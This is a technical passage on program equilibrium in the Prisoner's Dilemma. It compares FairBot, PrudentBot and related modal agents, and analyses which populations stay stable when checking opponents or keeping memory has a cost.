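The theorem covers only modal agents. A program that reads its opponent's source could follow FairBot's rule with one exception, "defect if the opponent's source is exactly CooperateBot's". It would earn 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from FairBot without checking any third game. But it would fail to recognise a CooperateBot with an added comment, a weakness it shares with CliqueBot. The third-party check is unavoidable for programs that judge opponents only by their behaviour.

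### How much longer is PrudentBot?

Let q stand for "my opponent cooperates with DefectBot", and let ⊞ mean "PA+1 proves". The last column gives PrudentBot's rule, using the extra symbol ⊞.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | PrudentBot, using ⊞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | □p | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | □p ∧ ⊞¬q |
| Symbols, leaving out brackets | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Boxes (□ or ⊞) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Deepest nesting | 1 | 2 | 1 |
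| Other programs mentioned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One new symbol removes four others and a layer of nesting, so most of these counts depend as much on the notation as on the program. The gap is even smaller in ordinary code. The Python version of DupocBot in Critch and colleagues takes five lines. PrudentBot would need the same five lines with a longer condition, two more lines for DefectBot, and a way to tell the proof checker about the extra axiom. If each player also had to write the proof checker, it would make up almost all of both programs, and the relative difference in their lengths would be tiny.

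A language designer could make PrudentBot simpler than FairBot by turning PrudentBot's rule into one built-in instruction, but that would be an odd language. In any language that builds rules out of proof searches, PrudentBot's rule contains all of FairBot's and more. No change of modal notation can reduce the last row of the table to zero, because of the theorem about rank 0.

### Exploiters without a third program

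Forum users have still tried to do without DefectBot, and the post *Yet More Modal Combat* gives a practical reason. PrudentBot's choice depends on how its opponent would act if someone replaced PrudentBot's code with DefectBot's. A real opponent in that position might notice something strange and behave in ways that reveal nothing about the actual game. The post's own design "only references the situation its actually in".

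That design uses a weak proof system W and a strong one S. It defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates. If only S proves this, it cooperates, and if neither does, it defects. The idea is that W is enough to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, while proving that a conditional cooperator does requires S.

Two other rank-0 rules come from a LessWrong discussion of PrudentBot. One cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that both players will make the same move. The other cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and doesn't prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". SharkBot, from a comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, cooperates if Payor's condition holds and PA doesn't prove that the opponent cooperates while SharkBot provably defects.

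With x for "I cooperate", and with PA and PA+1 as the weak and strong systems, the four rules give these payoffs:

| Design | Rule | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Own copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ ⊞¬q | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two proof systems | ¬□p ∧ ⊞p | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Same move | ¬□⊥ ∧ □(x ↔ p) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two conditionals | □(x → p) ∧ ¬□(¬x → p) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
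| SharkBot | □(□x → p) ∧ ¬□(p ∧ □¬x) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All the forum rules exploit CooperateBot and lose FairBot's cooperation, as the theorem implies. Each rule's formula contains a condition of the form "PA does not prove…". PA can't prove such a condition, so FairBot never finds a proof that the rule cooperates with it.

The person who proposed the two LessWrong rules blamed FairBot for this. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and the best reply would be to defect. On this view, FairBot punishes other programs for a move that would be right in a case that never arises. The objection has some merit, but a player who submits one of these rules still earns 1 from FairBot instead of 2.

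*Yet More Modal Combat* lists cooperation with "some fairbots" among the properties of its design, meaning FairBots that search for proofs in a strong enough system. But if proof length is unlimited and W can check any finite computation, no FairBot that proves only true statements cooperates with the design, whatever system it uses. Suppose one did. It would have found a proof that the design cooperates, and W could verify this and so prove that FairBot cooperates. The design would then defect, so FairBot would have proved something false. A tight limit on the length of W's proofs might leave some room for cooperation, because W could then be unable to follow FairBot's search to the end. The post does suggest a version in which W and S differ only in the proof length they allow.

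SharkBot does worst. Its proposer was "pretty sure" that it cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but was only half right about FairBot. SharkBot's first condition, "if my cooperation has a proof, the opponent cooperates", is trivially true of FairBot because it restates FairBot's rule. The second condition also holds, so SharkBot cooperates, but FairBot finds no proof of this and defects, leaving SharkBot with 0. Someone replying in the thread had warned that the added condition would cause trouble when taken literally as a statement about PA, and suggested looking for a better translation of the idea.

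The post's author proposed another variant, which looks for two proofs in PA. One shows that the opponent cooperates if the program's cooperation is provable, and the other shows that the opponent defects if the program's defection is provable. This variant also fails against FairBot. The author later found that it fails because it lacks the consistency assumption that PrudentBot gets from PA+1, and wrote that this problem "seems fatal".

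Running the variant's second search in PA+1 restores cooperation with FairBot, but the repaired variant also cooperates with CooperateBot. Substituting □p for x, as in the test that identified Payor's condition with FairBot's, makes the repaired rule equivalent to □p, which is FairBot's rule.

### When proofs have a length limit

Barasz and colleagues write that their agents have versions with a limit on proof length, and that all the theorems hold for these versions with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues are less sure that existing results in logic cover every modal agent, and list a bounded PrudentBot among their open problems.

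The second check is the difficult one. Suppose the opponent is DupocBot with a limit of k characters. To show that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot's search finds no proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove this by going through every string up to that length, since there are finitely many, but the proof grows exponentially with k.

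When a search through proofs of at most k characters fails, a certificate of the failure can't always fit into k characters too. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that AntiBot itself defects. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. A certificate of that failure would prove that AntiBot defects. If it fit into k characters, AntiBot would find it and the search would succeed, which is a contradiction.

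AntiBot is artificial, but DupocBot's search against DefectBot raises a closely related problem. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. PA proves Con(n) for each particular n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least nᵋ characters for some fixed ε above 0, which may be far fewer than n. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether about n characters are enough. They call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no solution.

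EBot is an exploiter that simulates its opponents. It cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with either CooperateBot or a simulated EBot. It earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against a copy of itself. EBot also cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot has to prove this within k characters, and the proof must show that DupocBot's own k-character search against DefectBot fails. If the proof fits, both earn 2; otherwise DupocBot defects and EBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues report DupocBot's defection by convention and repeat their analysis with mutual cooperation.

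They trace the problem back to PrudentBot and remark that, with budgets, there is no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget". That is true in their framework, where all programs share one proof system. But a bounded PrudentBot could in principle keep PA+1 for its second search. The proof it needs there is short, because the extra axiom of PA+1 rules out contradictions of every length. This looks like a way around the bounded consistency problem for opponents that search in PA. However, the program must then specify two proof systems, so the shorter description, with a single system, is still the one in doubt. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, such details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot than for DupocBot.

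### Opponents that PrudentBot handles badly

PrudentBot has the best row in the four-program table, but no program is best in general. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Modal agents can't recognise a program by its text, but Barasz and colleagues report a similar result for them. Whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, there is a third modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

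Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. TitForTatBot, which Duclaux and colleagues study, cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. WaitFairBot is a family of programs numbered by K. Program K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates, where PA+0 is plain PA. The table shows what three programs earn against these opponents.

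| Opponent | CooperateBot earns | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrollBot | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| JustBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| WaitFairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot was supposed to fix FairBot's failure to exploit CooperateBot, but it fails in the same way against JustBot. JustBot cooperates with PrudentBot because PrudentBot cooperates with *FairBot*, and it would do so whatever PrudentBot did against JustBot itself. PrudentBot could therefore defect and score 3, but it cooperates and forgoes the gain. Any modal agent that cooperates with FairBot must do the same, because JustBot and FairBot cooperate with exactly the same programs and modal agents respond only to behaviour. A program that compares texts could tell the two apart and take the extra point.

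A different limit is that no modal agent that defects against DefectBot can get every version of WaitFairBot to cooperate. WaitFairBot defects against everyone at levels 0 to K, so through level K it behaves exactly like DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection by some level. If K is higher than that level, the agent is already defecting when WaitFairBot first checks whether to cooperate, and WaitFairBot then defects permanently. FairBot and PrudentBot fail even at K = 0, because PA would have to prove its own consistency. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 does cooperate with WaitFairBot at K = 0, but it fails at K = 1.

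Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, and doubt that a TrollBot or JustBot would arise naturally. They concede that this argument is informal. It seems right about TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot. TitForTatBot is harder to dismiss, because it has a single condition and somebody who dislikes the exploitation of CooperateBot could easily submit it. PrudentBot earns less than FairBot against TitForTatBot because it exploits CooperateBot.

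### Simplest for which job?

Each added requirement rules out the simplest program that met the earlier ones.

| Requirements | A short modal program that meets them | Rank | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cooperates with a defector | DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| …and cooperates with its own copy | FairBot | 0 | 1 |
| …and defects against CooperateBot | Two proof systems | 0 | 2 |
| …and cooperates with FairBot | PrudentBot | 1 | 2 |

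The step from the second row to the third is well supported because FairBot is the only rule of depth 1 that meets the first two requirements, and it cooperates with CooperateBot. The theorem about rank 0 also supports the step to the last row, since it shows that any modal program in that row must mention at least one other program. It doesn't show that PrudentBot is the shortest program in that row.

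So which conditional cooperator is simplest depends on what the program is required to do. FairBot is the simplest for a player who wants a program that cooperates with its own copy and that nobody can exploit. A player who also wants to defect against CooperateBot for the third point needs a longer program. That program must refer to a third party if it and FairBot are to cooperate.

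## Equilibrium analysis: whether FairBots stay stable when checking has a cost

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, since nobody can earn more than 2 against an unexploitable program. But a player who replaces FairBot with the simpler CooperateBot also earns 2, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance in a large population. If running a proof search reduces a player's payoff at all, CooperateBot does strictly better against FairBot than another FairBot does, so two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium.

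### When checking is free

Suppose players meet at random in a large population of FairBots and CooperateBots, and let x be the share of CooperateBots. Everyone cooperates and earns 2. A newcomer who submits DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, which averages 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. This is more than 2 only if x is above one half. A newcomer who submits PrudentBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 2 from each FairBot, which averages 2 + x. This is more than 2 whenever x is positive.

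| Share of CooperateBots | FairBot and CooperateBot earn | DefectBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

A population of FairBots can therefore include a large minority of CooperateBots without defectors invading. The limit depends on the payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues set the payoff for mutual defection to 0 instead of 1, so their DefectBot earns 3x, where x is the share of CooperateBots, and invades only when x is above two thirds.

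Nothing keeps x below the limit, though. CooperateBots and FairBots earn the same, so their shares change only by chance, a process called neutral drift. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) shows that a single neutral mutant in a population of N eventually takes over with probability 1/N. By the same reasoning, its descendants reach half the population with probability 2/N. In a population of 100 FairBots, about one CooperateBot mutant in 50 would spread that far and allow DefectBots to spread.

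García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this kind of path an indirect invasion. In their example from the repeated game, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Unconditional defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players directly. But unconditional cooperators can drift in, and once they are common enough, defectors can invade by exploiting them.

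FairBots recover from such an invasion more easily than tit-for-tat players do. Let d be the share of DefectBots and c the share of CooperateBots, with FairBots making up the rest. FairBot then earns 2 − d, CooperateBot 2 − 2d and DefectBot 1 + 2c. FairBots therefore gain on CooperateBots as long as any DefectBots remain. Once FairBots outnumber CooperateBots, they earn more than DefectBots too. FairBots can even invade a population made up entirely of DefectBots, because a lone FairBot earns 1 like everyone else, and a second gives both an advantage. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns less than they do because it loses the first round of every match.

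Traulsen and Hauert also have a method for estimating how much time a population spends in each state. It assumes that mutations are very rare and that players copy anyone who earns more, tossing a coin when earnings are equal. For FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot with free checking, the method gives times in the ratio N + 1 to 1 to 2, where N is the population size. A population of 100 would consist of FairBots about 97% of the time. Drift does undermine FairBots, but slowly, and the population later returns to FairBots.

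### A charge for each layer of checking

Scott Garrabrant's post *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* subtracts a small penalty ε from a player's usual payoff for each unit of depth in its checking. The penalty is zero for CooperateBot and DefectBot, ε for FairBot and 2ε for PrudentBot. Each entry in the following table is the row program's payoff after the penalty.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
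|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | **3** | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 − ε | 1 − ε | 2 − ε | **2 − ε** |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 − 2ε | 1 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε |

The bold entry in each column marks the best response to that opponent. FairBot is the best response to PrudentBot because it gets the same cooperation for half the charge. CooperateBot is the best response to FairBot because it gets that cooperation without the charge. DefectBot is the best response to CooperateBot, since checking is pointless against an opponent that always cooperates. DefectBot is also the best response to itself. Mutual defection is therefore the only pure equilibrium among the four programs, that is, the only equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random.

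So pressure towards simplicity leads from FairBot to CooperateBot, which is even simpler, and then to the program that exploits CooperateBot.

The cost of checking also makes a population of DefectBots stable. If FairBots make up a share f of the population, they earn 1 + f − ε, while DefectBots earn 1, so FairBots lose ground when f is less than ε. When checking was free, two FairBots were enough to start a recovery.

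### CooperateBots as free riders

FairBots make defection unprofitable, and CooperateBots benefit from this without doing any checking. Research on public goods calls people in this position second-order free riders, because they contribute to the public good but leave it to others to punish those who don't. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) reports that, without additional incentives, these free riders prevail over the punishers, and the threat of punishment disappears. Drift can also remove the threat. According to *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014), once everyone contributes, punishers become hard to tell from non-punishers, selection between them stops, and defectors can later invade more easily.

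Unlike punishers, who give up some of their own payoff to harm a defector, FairBot earns 1 by defecting against DefectBot and would earn 0 by cooperating. Only the proof search lowers its payoff, and it runs that search against every opponent, including harmless ones. This is closer to "pool punishment", in which people pay into a fund before anyone has cheated. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* notes that pool punishment makes second-order free riders easy to identify. Both papers report that pool punishment can work better than individual punishment if it also punishes those free riders.

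PrudentBot punishes CooperateBots by exploiting them. Garrabrant describes CooperateBots as refusing to give up points to punish bad actors, and FairBots as refusing to give up points to punish the non-punishers. No other program has to punish the FairBots in turn, because PrudentBot can make up for the points it loses on its extra check with the points it takes from CooperateBots. This prevents an endless regress of punishers.

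### A mixture that sustains cooperation

Garrabrant found that the three programs other than DefectBot can hold one another in balance. Let c, f and p be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. They can be shares of a population, or the probabilities with which a single player picks each program. The average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2(c + f) = 2 − 2p
- FairBot: 2 − ε
- PrudentBot: 3c + 2(f + p) − 2ε = 2 + c − 2ε

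In a mixed equilibrium, all the programs in use must earn the same, since otherwise players would switch to the better ones. CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same if 2p = ε, where p is PrudentBot's share, so p = ε/2. FairBot and PrudentBot earn the same if CooperateBot's share, c, equals ε. The remaining 1 − 3ε/2 are FairBots, and everyone earns 2 − ε.

With ε = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Program | Share | Payoff before the charge | Charge | Payoff |
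|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 10% | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| FairBot | 85% | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 5% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| DefectBot | 0% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

DefectBot would earn only 1 + 2ε, so nobody wants to submit it as long as ε is at most 1/3. Everyone would also earn 1.9 in a population of FairBots alone. The checking that CooperateBots save the population is exactly offset by the losses from exploitation, since a CooperateBot loses 2 whenever a PrudentBot exploits it and the PrudentBot gains only 1.

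A second mixed equilibrium has a share ε of FairBots and the rest DefectBots, and everyone earns 1. It is unstable, because slightly more FairBots would give FairBots the advantage and slightly fewer would give it to DefectBots. One of the post's readers found another equilibrium, which uses all four programs but exists only when ε is between 1/4 and 1/3.

PrudentBot is necessary for the good outcome, though the chain of best responses doesn't fully show why. Without it, CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot still have a mostly cooperative equilibrium, with shares of 1/2 − ε, 1/2 and ε, in which DefectBots limit the number of CooperateBots. Everyone earns 2 − 2ε, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1. But this mixture is unstable, and the only stable state of the three-program population is universal defection. PrudentBots added to the mixture would earn 2.1 at the same ε and displace the DefectBots, because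 they can exploit CooperateBots without losing the cooperation of FairBots.

### Why no other modal agent does better

An equilibrium among four programs might collapse when someone adds a fifth, but Garrabrant proved that no modal agent can earn more than 2 − ε against the cooperative mixture. The proof considers each possible depth in turn.

The only programs at depth 0 are CooperateBot and DefectBot, which earn 2 − ε and 1 + 2ε. Checking reduces the payoff of a program of depth 2 or more by at least 2ε. FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, so before this reduction a program can get at most 2 from each of them and 3 from CooperateBot. PrudentBot already gets these maximums, so a deeper program can at best equal it.

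The remaining case is depth 1, where a program could improve on PrudentBot by getting the same results for a charge of only ε. To profit, it would have to defect against CooperateBot and still reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. Cooperating with CooperateBot would limit its payoff to 2 before the charge, and giving up FairBot's cooperation would lose it far more than it could gain by exploiting CooperateBots. The theorem about rank 0 doesn't rule such a program out, because a program of depth 1 may refer to DefectBot or another simple third program.

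The level-by-level method of Barasz and colleagues shows why no program of depth 1 can exploit CooperateBot and still get FairBot to cooperate. At level 0, where every proof search succeeds, FairBot cooperates with every program, just as CooperateBot does. At level 1, a program of depth 1 can base its choice only on how its opponent behaves at level 0, so it has to treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike. CooperateBot is the same at every level, so the program's behaviour towards it never changes after level 1. A program that exploits CooperateBot must therefore already defect against it at level 1, which means it defects against FairBot there as well. FairBot ends up cooperating only with programs that cooperate with it at every level, so it defects against this program from level 2 onwards.

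PrudentBot avoids this trap by using its second unit of depth to delay defection. Its search in PA+1 skips level 0, so it still cooperates with CooperateBot at level 1 and starts to defect at level 2, by which point FairBot and CooperateBot have behaved differently towards DefectBot.

### Cycles around the equilibrium

The best responses show that no single player gains by leaving the mixture, but they don't show whether a population would reach it. Garrabrant simulated a population in which each program's share grows in proportion to its average payoff. The cooperative mixture was unstable, and after a small disturbance the shares spiralled slowly outwards.

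For small ε, and from almost every starting mix of all four programs, the population ended up in a large cycle. Most of the time, the population is almost all FairBots. CooperateBots slowly become common because they lose no payoff to checking, and PrudentBots then multiply by exploiting them. Once CooperateBots are scarce again, FairBots replace the PrudentBots, which lose more to checking. DefectBots stay very rare throughout. A population that starts with almost no conditional cooperators still ends in universal defection, but fewer starting points lead there as ε shrinks.

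DefectBots also profit from CooperateBots, but they don't take over during the second stage because PrudentBots gain an advantage at a lower share of CooperateBots. With ε = 0.1, in a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, PrudentBot earns more than the average once CooperateBots exceed 11%, while DefectBot does so only once they exceed 47%. PrudentBots usually reduce the number of CooperateBots long before their share reaches 47%.

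Garrabrant did not prove that the spiral goes outwards, but a theorem in Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) settles the matter for the three programs in the mixture. They form a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which CooperateBot displaces FairBot, PrudentBot displaces CooperateBot and FairBot displaces PrudentBot. Each of these contests has two relevant numbers:

| Winner and loser | Winner's gain | Loser's loss |
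|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot displaces FairBot | ε | ε |
| PrudentBot displaces CooperateBot | 1 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε |
| FairBot displaces PrudentBot | ε | ε |

The gain is how much more the winner earns against the loser than two copies of the loser earn against each other. The loss is how much less the loser earns against the winner than two copies of the winner earn against each other. The mixture is stable if the product of the gains is larger than the product of the losses. Here the product of the gains is smaller by ε², so the shares move away from the mixture and towards increasingly lopsided populations. The difference comes entirely from the middle row, because CooperateBot loses more from being exploited than PrudentBot gains from exploiting it. With ε = 0.1 the difference is only 0.01, which is consistent with the slow spiral in the simulation.

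A population without DefectBots never acquires any in this model, so the theorem also proves that the mixture is unstable in the four-program population. The evidence that DefectBots stay rare during the large cycle comes from Garrabrant's simulation, not from the theorem.

The theorem implies that every program's share falls closer to zero in each round of the cycle before it recovers. In an infinite population the share always recovers, but in a finite one the last PrudentBot would eventually disappear during a long spell of FairBots. With no PrudentBots to stop them, CooperateBots would then take over, and DefectBots would follow.

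Traulsen and Hauert's method for rare mutations gives an even worse result for cooperation when it includes all four programs and a positive ε. CooperateBots replace FairBots completely before another mutant appears. The next successful mutant is equally likely to be a PrudentBot, which leads back to FairBots, or a DefectBot, which nothing can displace. On average, the population returns to FairBots only once before DefectBots take over permanently. The method exaggerates the danger when ε is tiny, because it treats every difference in payoff as decisive, however small. But it does show that PrudentBots have to be present *before* CooperateBots take over.

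In Garrabrant's other simulation, players joined a growing population one at a time, and each permanently chose the program that would earn the most against those already there. Unless the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots, newcomers kept alternating between FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot and never chose DefectBot.

Hofbauer and Sigmund also cover this kind of process. When the product of the losses is larger, the shares of the three programs settle into a closed loop. With ε = 0.1, FairBots stay between 80% and 90%, CooperateBots between about 5% and 11%, and PrudentBots between about 5% and 10%. Players who work out the best response therefore stay close to the cooperative mixture, while players who copy successful neighbours swing further and further from it.

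### Separate costs for FairBot and PrudentBot

Charging by depth makes PrudentBot exactly twice as expensive as FairBot. Charging for source code could make the difference much smaller, and charging for running time could make it much larger. So let FairBot cost a and PrudentBot cost b, with b greater than a. Setting the payoffs equal as before gives:

- PrudentBot's share: a/2
- CooperateBot's share: b − a
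- FairBot's share: 1 − b + a/2
- everyone's payoff: 2 − a

DefectBot would earn 1 + 2(b − a). If b is at most (1 + a)/2, this is no more than 2 − a, so the equilibrium holds.

| a | b | CooperateBots | FairBots | PrudentBots | Payoff | DefectBot would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
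| 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

In the second row, CooperateBot gets 2 from 95% of the population, an average of 1.9. FairBot gets 2 and loses 0.1 to checking. PrudentBot gets 3 from 30% and 2 from 70%, an average of 2.3, and loses 0.4 to checking. All three end up with 1.9, so the formulas hold.

The share of CooperateBots that survives equals b − a, the extra cost of exploiting. When this cost rises, more CooperateBots survive, because PrudentBot must exploit more of them to cover its costs. The share of PrudentBots stays at 5% in the first three rows. The higher cost doesn't lower anyone's payoff until CooperateBots become so common that playing DefectBot becomes worthwhile.

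Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, found the same pattern in a different game. Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI made by a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000, and if it defects, Bobble takes everything. Alice can first pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble's AI defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking.

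If the simulation cost $14,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but the AI would defect 14% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is typical of such games. Between certain critical values, changing the cost of checking affects how the checked player behaves but not how the checker behaves, because each player's probabilities have to keep the *other* player indifferent. Likewise, in Garrabrant's game, the cost of FairBot's check determines the number of PrudentBots, and the extra cost of PrudentBot's check determines the number of CooperateBots.

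Both games also have an equilibrium without trust. Alice can walk away because she expects the AI to defect, just as everyone can submit DefectBot. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that the equilibrium with simulation is better for both players than walking away but falls short of the best possible outcome. The cooperative mixture also falls short, since everyone earns 2 − a instead of the 2 they would earn with full trust.

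A fixed charge per program is a simplification. Some readers of Garrabrant's post suggested charging for the length of the proof or of the opponent's code, so FairBot would be charged less for checking CooperateBot than for checking another FairBot. PrudentBot's share would then be half of FairBot's average charge, and the other shares would be harder to calculate.

### Could a pure equilibrium be cooperative?

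Garrabrant conjectures that mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium among all modal agents, not just these four. This would follow from the simpler claim that if two agents of the same depth cooperate, one of them can be replaced by a shallower agent without losing the other's cooperation. One player could then always do less checking. The claim holds for two FairBots, where CooperateBot can replace one of them, and for two PrudentBots, where FairBot can. Nobody has proved it in general.

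Variants of FairBot with extra boxes, such as □□p, aren't counterexamples to the conjecture. They all cooperate with CooperateBot, so a player facing any of them can stop checking altogether. A counterexample would have to defect against every program that checks less than it does.

PrudentBot becomes such a program if the charge treats a search in PA+1 as a single layer. Its two searches are then both at depth 1, so its charge is ε, the same as FairBot's. Only CooperateBot and DefectBot avoid the charge, and CooperateBot earns 0 against PrudentBot while DefectBot earns 1. Every other modal agent loses at least ε and can't get more than 2 before the charge, because PrudentBot can't be exploited. Two PrudentBots, earning 2 − ε each, would therefore be in a pure equilibrium among all modal agents. This way of counting makes the conjecture false, although it doesn't change PrudentBot's behaviour.

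Charging for each search would double PrudentBot's cost. Even if PrudentBot and FairBot had equal costs, PrudentBot's equilibrium would be weak, because a FairBot earns as much against PrudentBots as they earn against each other. FairBots could drift in, and once the share of PrudentBots fell below ε/2, CooperateBot would earn more than either.

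## Equilibrium analysis: repeated games with a charge for memory

A charge for complexity also undermines cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can't read each other's strategies. A conditional cooperator then needs memory instead of proofs, and economists have studied charges for memory since the 1980s. The best-known conditional cooperators fail for the same reason as FairBot. But the repeated game also has a pure equilibrium in which both players incur the charge and cooperate. Garrabrant conjectures that no such equilibrium exists for modal agents charged by depth. The machines in the repeated-game equilibrium exploit CooperateBot.

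### Strategies as small machines

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) had each player choose a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, C or D, and the next state for each possible move by the opponent. Two such machines eventually return to a pair of states they have already been in, and then repeat the same cycle of moves forever. A player's payoff is the average per round over that cycle, so the rounds before the cycle don't count.

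| Machine | States | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 | cooperates in every round |
| DefectBot | 1 | defects in every round |
| Tit for tat | 2 | cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move |
| Grim trigger | 2 | cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever |
| Three-round punisher | 4 | answers a defection with three defections, then cooperates again |

Rubinstein's players pay a small fee in each round for every state in their machine, even if the machine never uses it. The fee is for running a rule of behaviour, not for working out which rule is best. Rubinstein called this measure of complexity "fairly naive", and it ignores how complicated the rules for changing state are.

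### Why grim trigger fails

Two grim triggers cooperate forever and average 2 each, so neither enters its punishment state. With a fee of λ per state, each player earns 2 − 2λ, because grim trigger has two states. A player who switches to CooperateBot, which has one state, gets the same cooperation and earns 2 − λ. Two grim triggers are therefore not in equilibrium for any positive λ, and neither are two copies of tit for tat, for the same reason.

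Grim trigger's punishment state, like FairBot's proof search, deters defectors only while a player keeps it despite the charge. CooperateBots avoid the charge but allow defectors to invade. Rubinstein compared unused punishments to social institutions and human abilities, which people tend to lose without regular use.

### What survives a tiny fee

Rubinstein made the charge for memory infinitesimal, so players care first about their average payoff and prefer a machine with fewer states only when payoffs tie. He also required a semi-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. At every point during play, neither player must want to replace their machine, given that the opponent's machine continues from its current state.

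Mutual cooperation can't meet this requirement. Once two machines cooperate permanently, either player can switch to CooperateBot, which has the fewest possible states, without changing any later move. If both switch, each then prefers DefectBot.

Rubinstein proved that only two kinds of outcome survive: permanent mutual defection, and turn-taking, in which the players alternate between exploiting each other by defecting while the other cooperates. With payoffs of 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, each averages 1.5. Turn-taking survives because it needs no extra state for punishment. A player whose turn it is to defect keeps defecting until the other cooperates, and the machine needs that defecting state anyway.

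*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) drops the requirement about replacing machines during play. Players then choose a machine once, at the start, and some cooperation becomes possible again. Every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table, so the players' long-run moves are either a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection or a mixture of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates. Payoffs on the first diagonal are always attainable. To sustain mutual cooperation, a machine has to use its punishment states in an opening phase, so that a player who leaves them out loses the later cooperation.

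Rubinstein and Abreu also proved that a best reply never needs more states than the opponent's machine has. The opponent's future behaviour depends only on its current state, so the reply needs only one instruction for each of those states. A player with the larger machine could therefore do as well with fewer states, so the two machines in any equilibrium are the same size.

In 1990, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram changed the measure of complexity to include the transitions between states. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) reports that the players then make a one-shot equilibrium move in every round, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they always defect. An opening phase no longer helps. A machine that reacts to its opponent needs more transitions than one that makes the same moves regardless, and two machines that follow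 the plan never need to react. Players therefore drop the reactions, which leaves nothing to deter a defector.

### Which machines withstand mutants

A population's machine might be stable even if a single rational player would not choose it, or the other way round. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, considered a population in which everyone uses the same machine and a few mutants appear. Their test compares the usual machine with the mutant in three steps:

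1. Which of them earns more against the usual machine?
2. If they tie, which earns more against the mutant?
3. If they tie again, which has fewer states?

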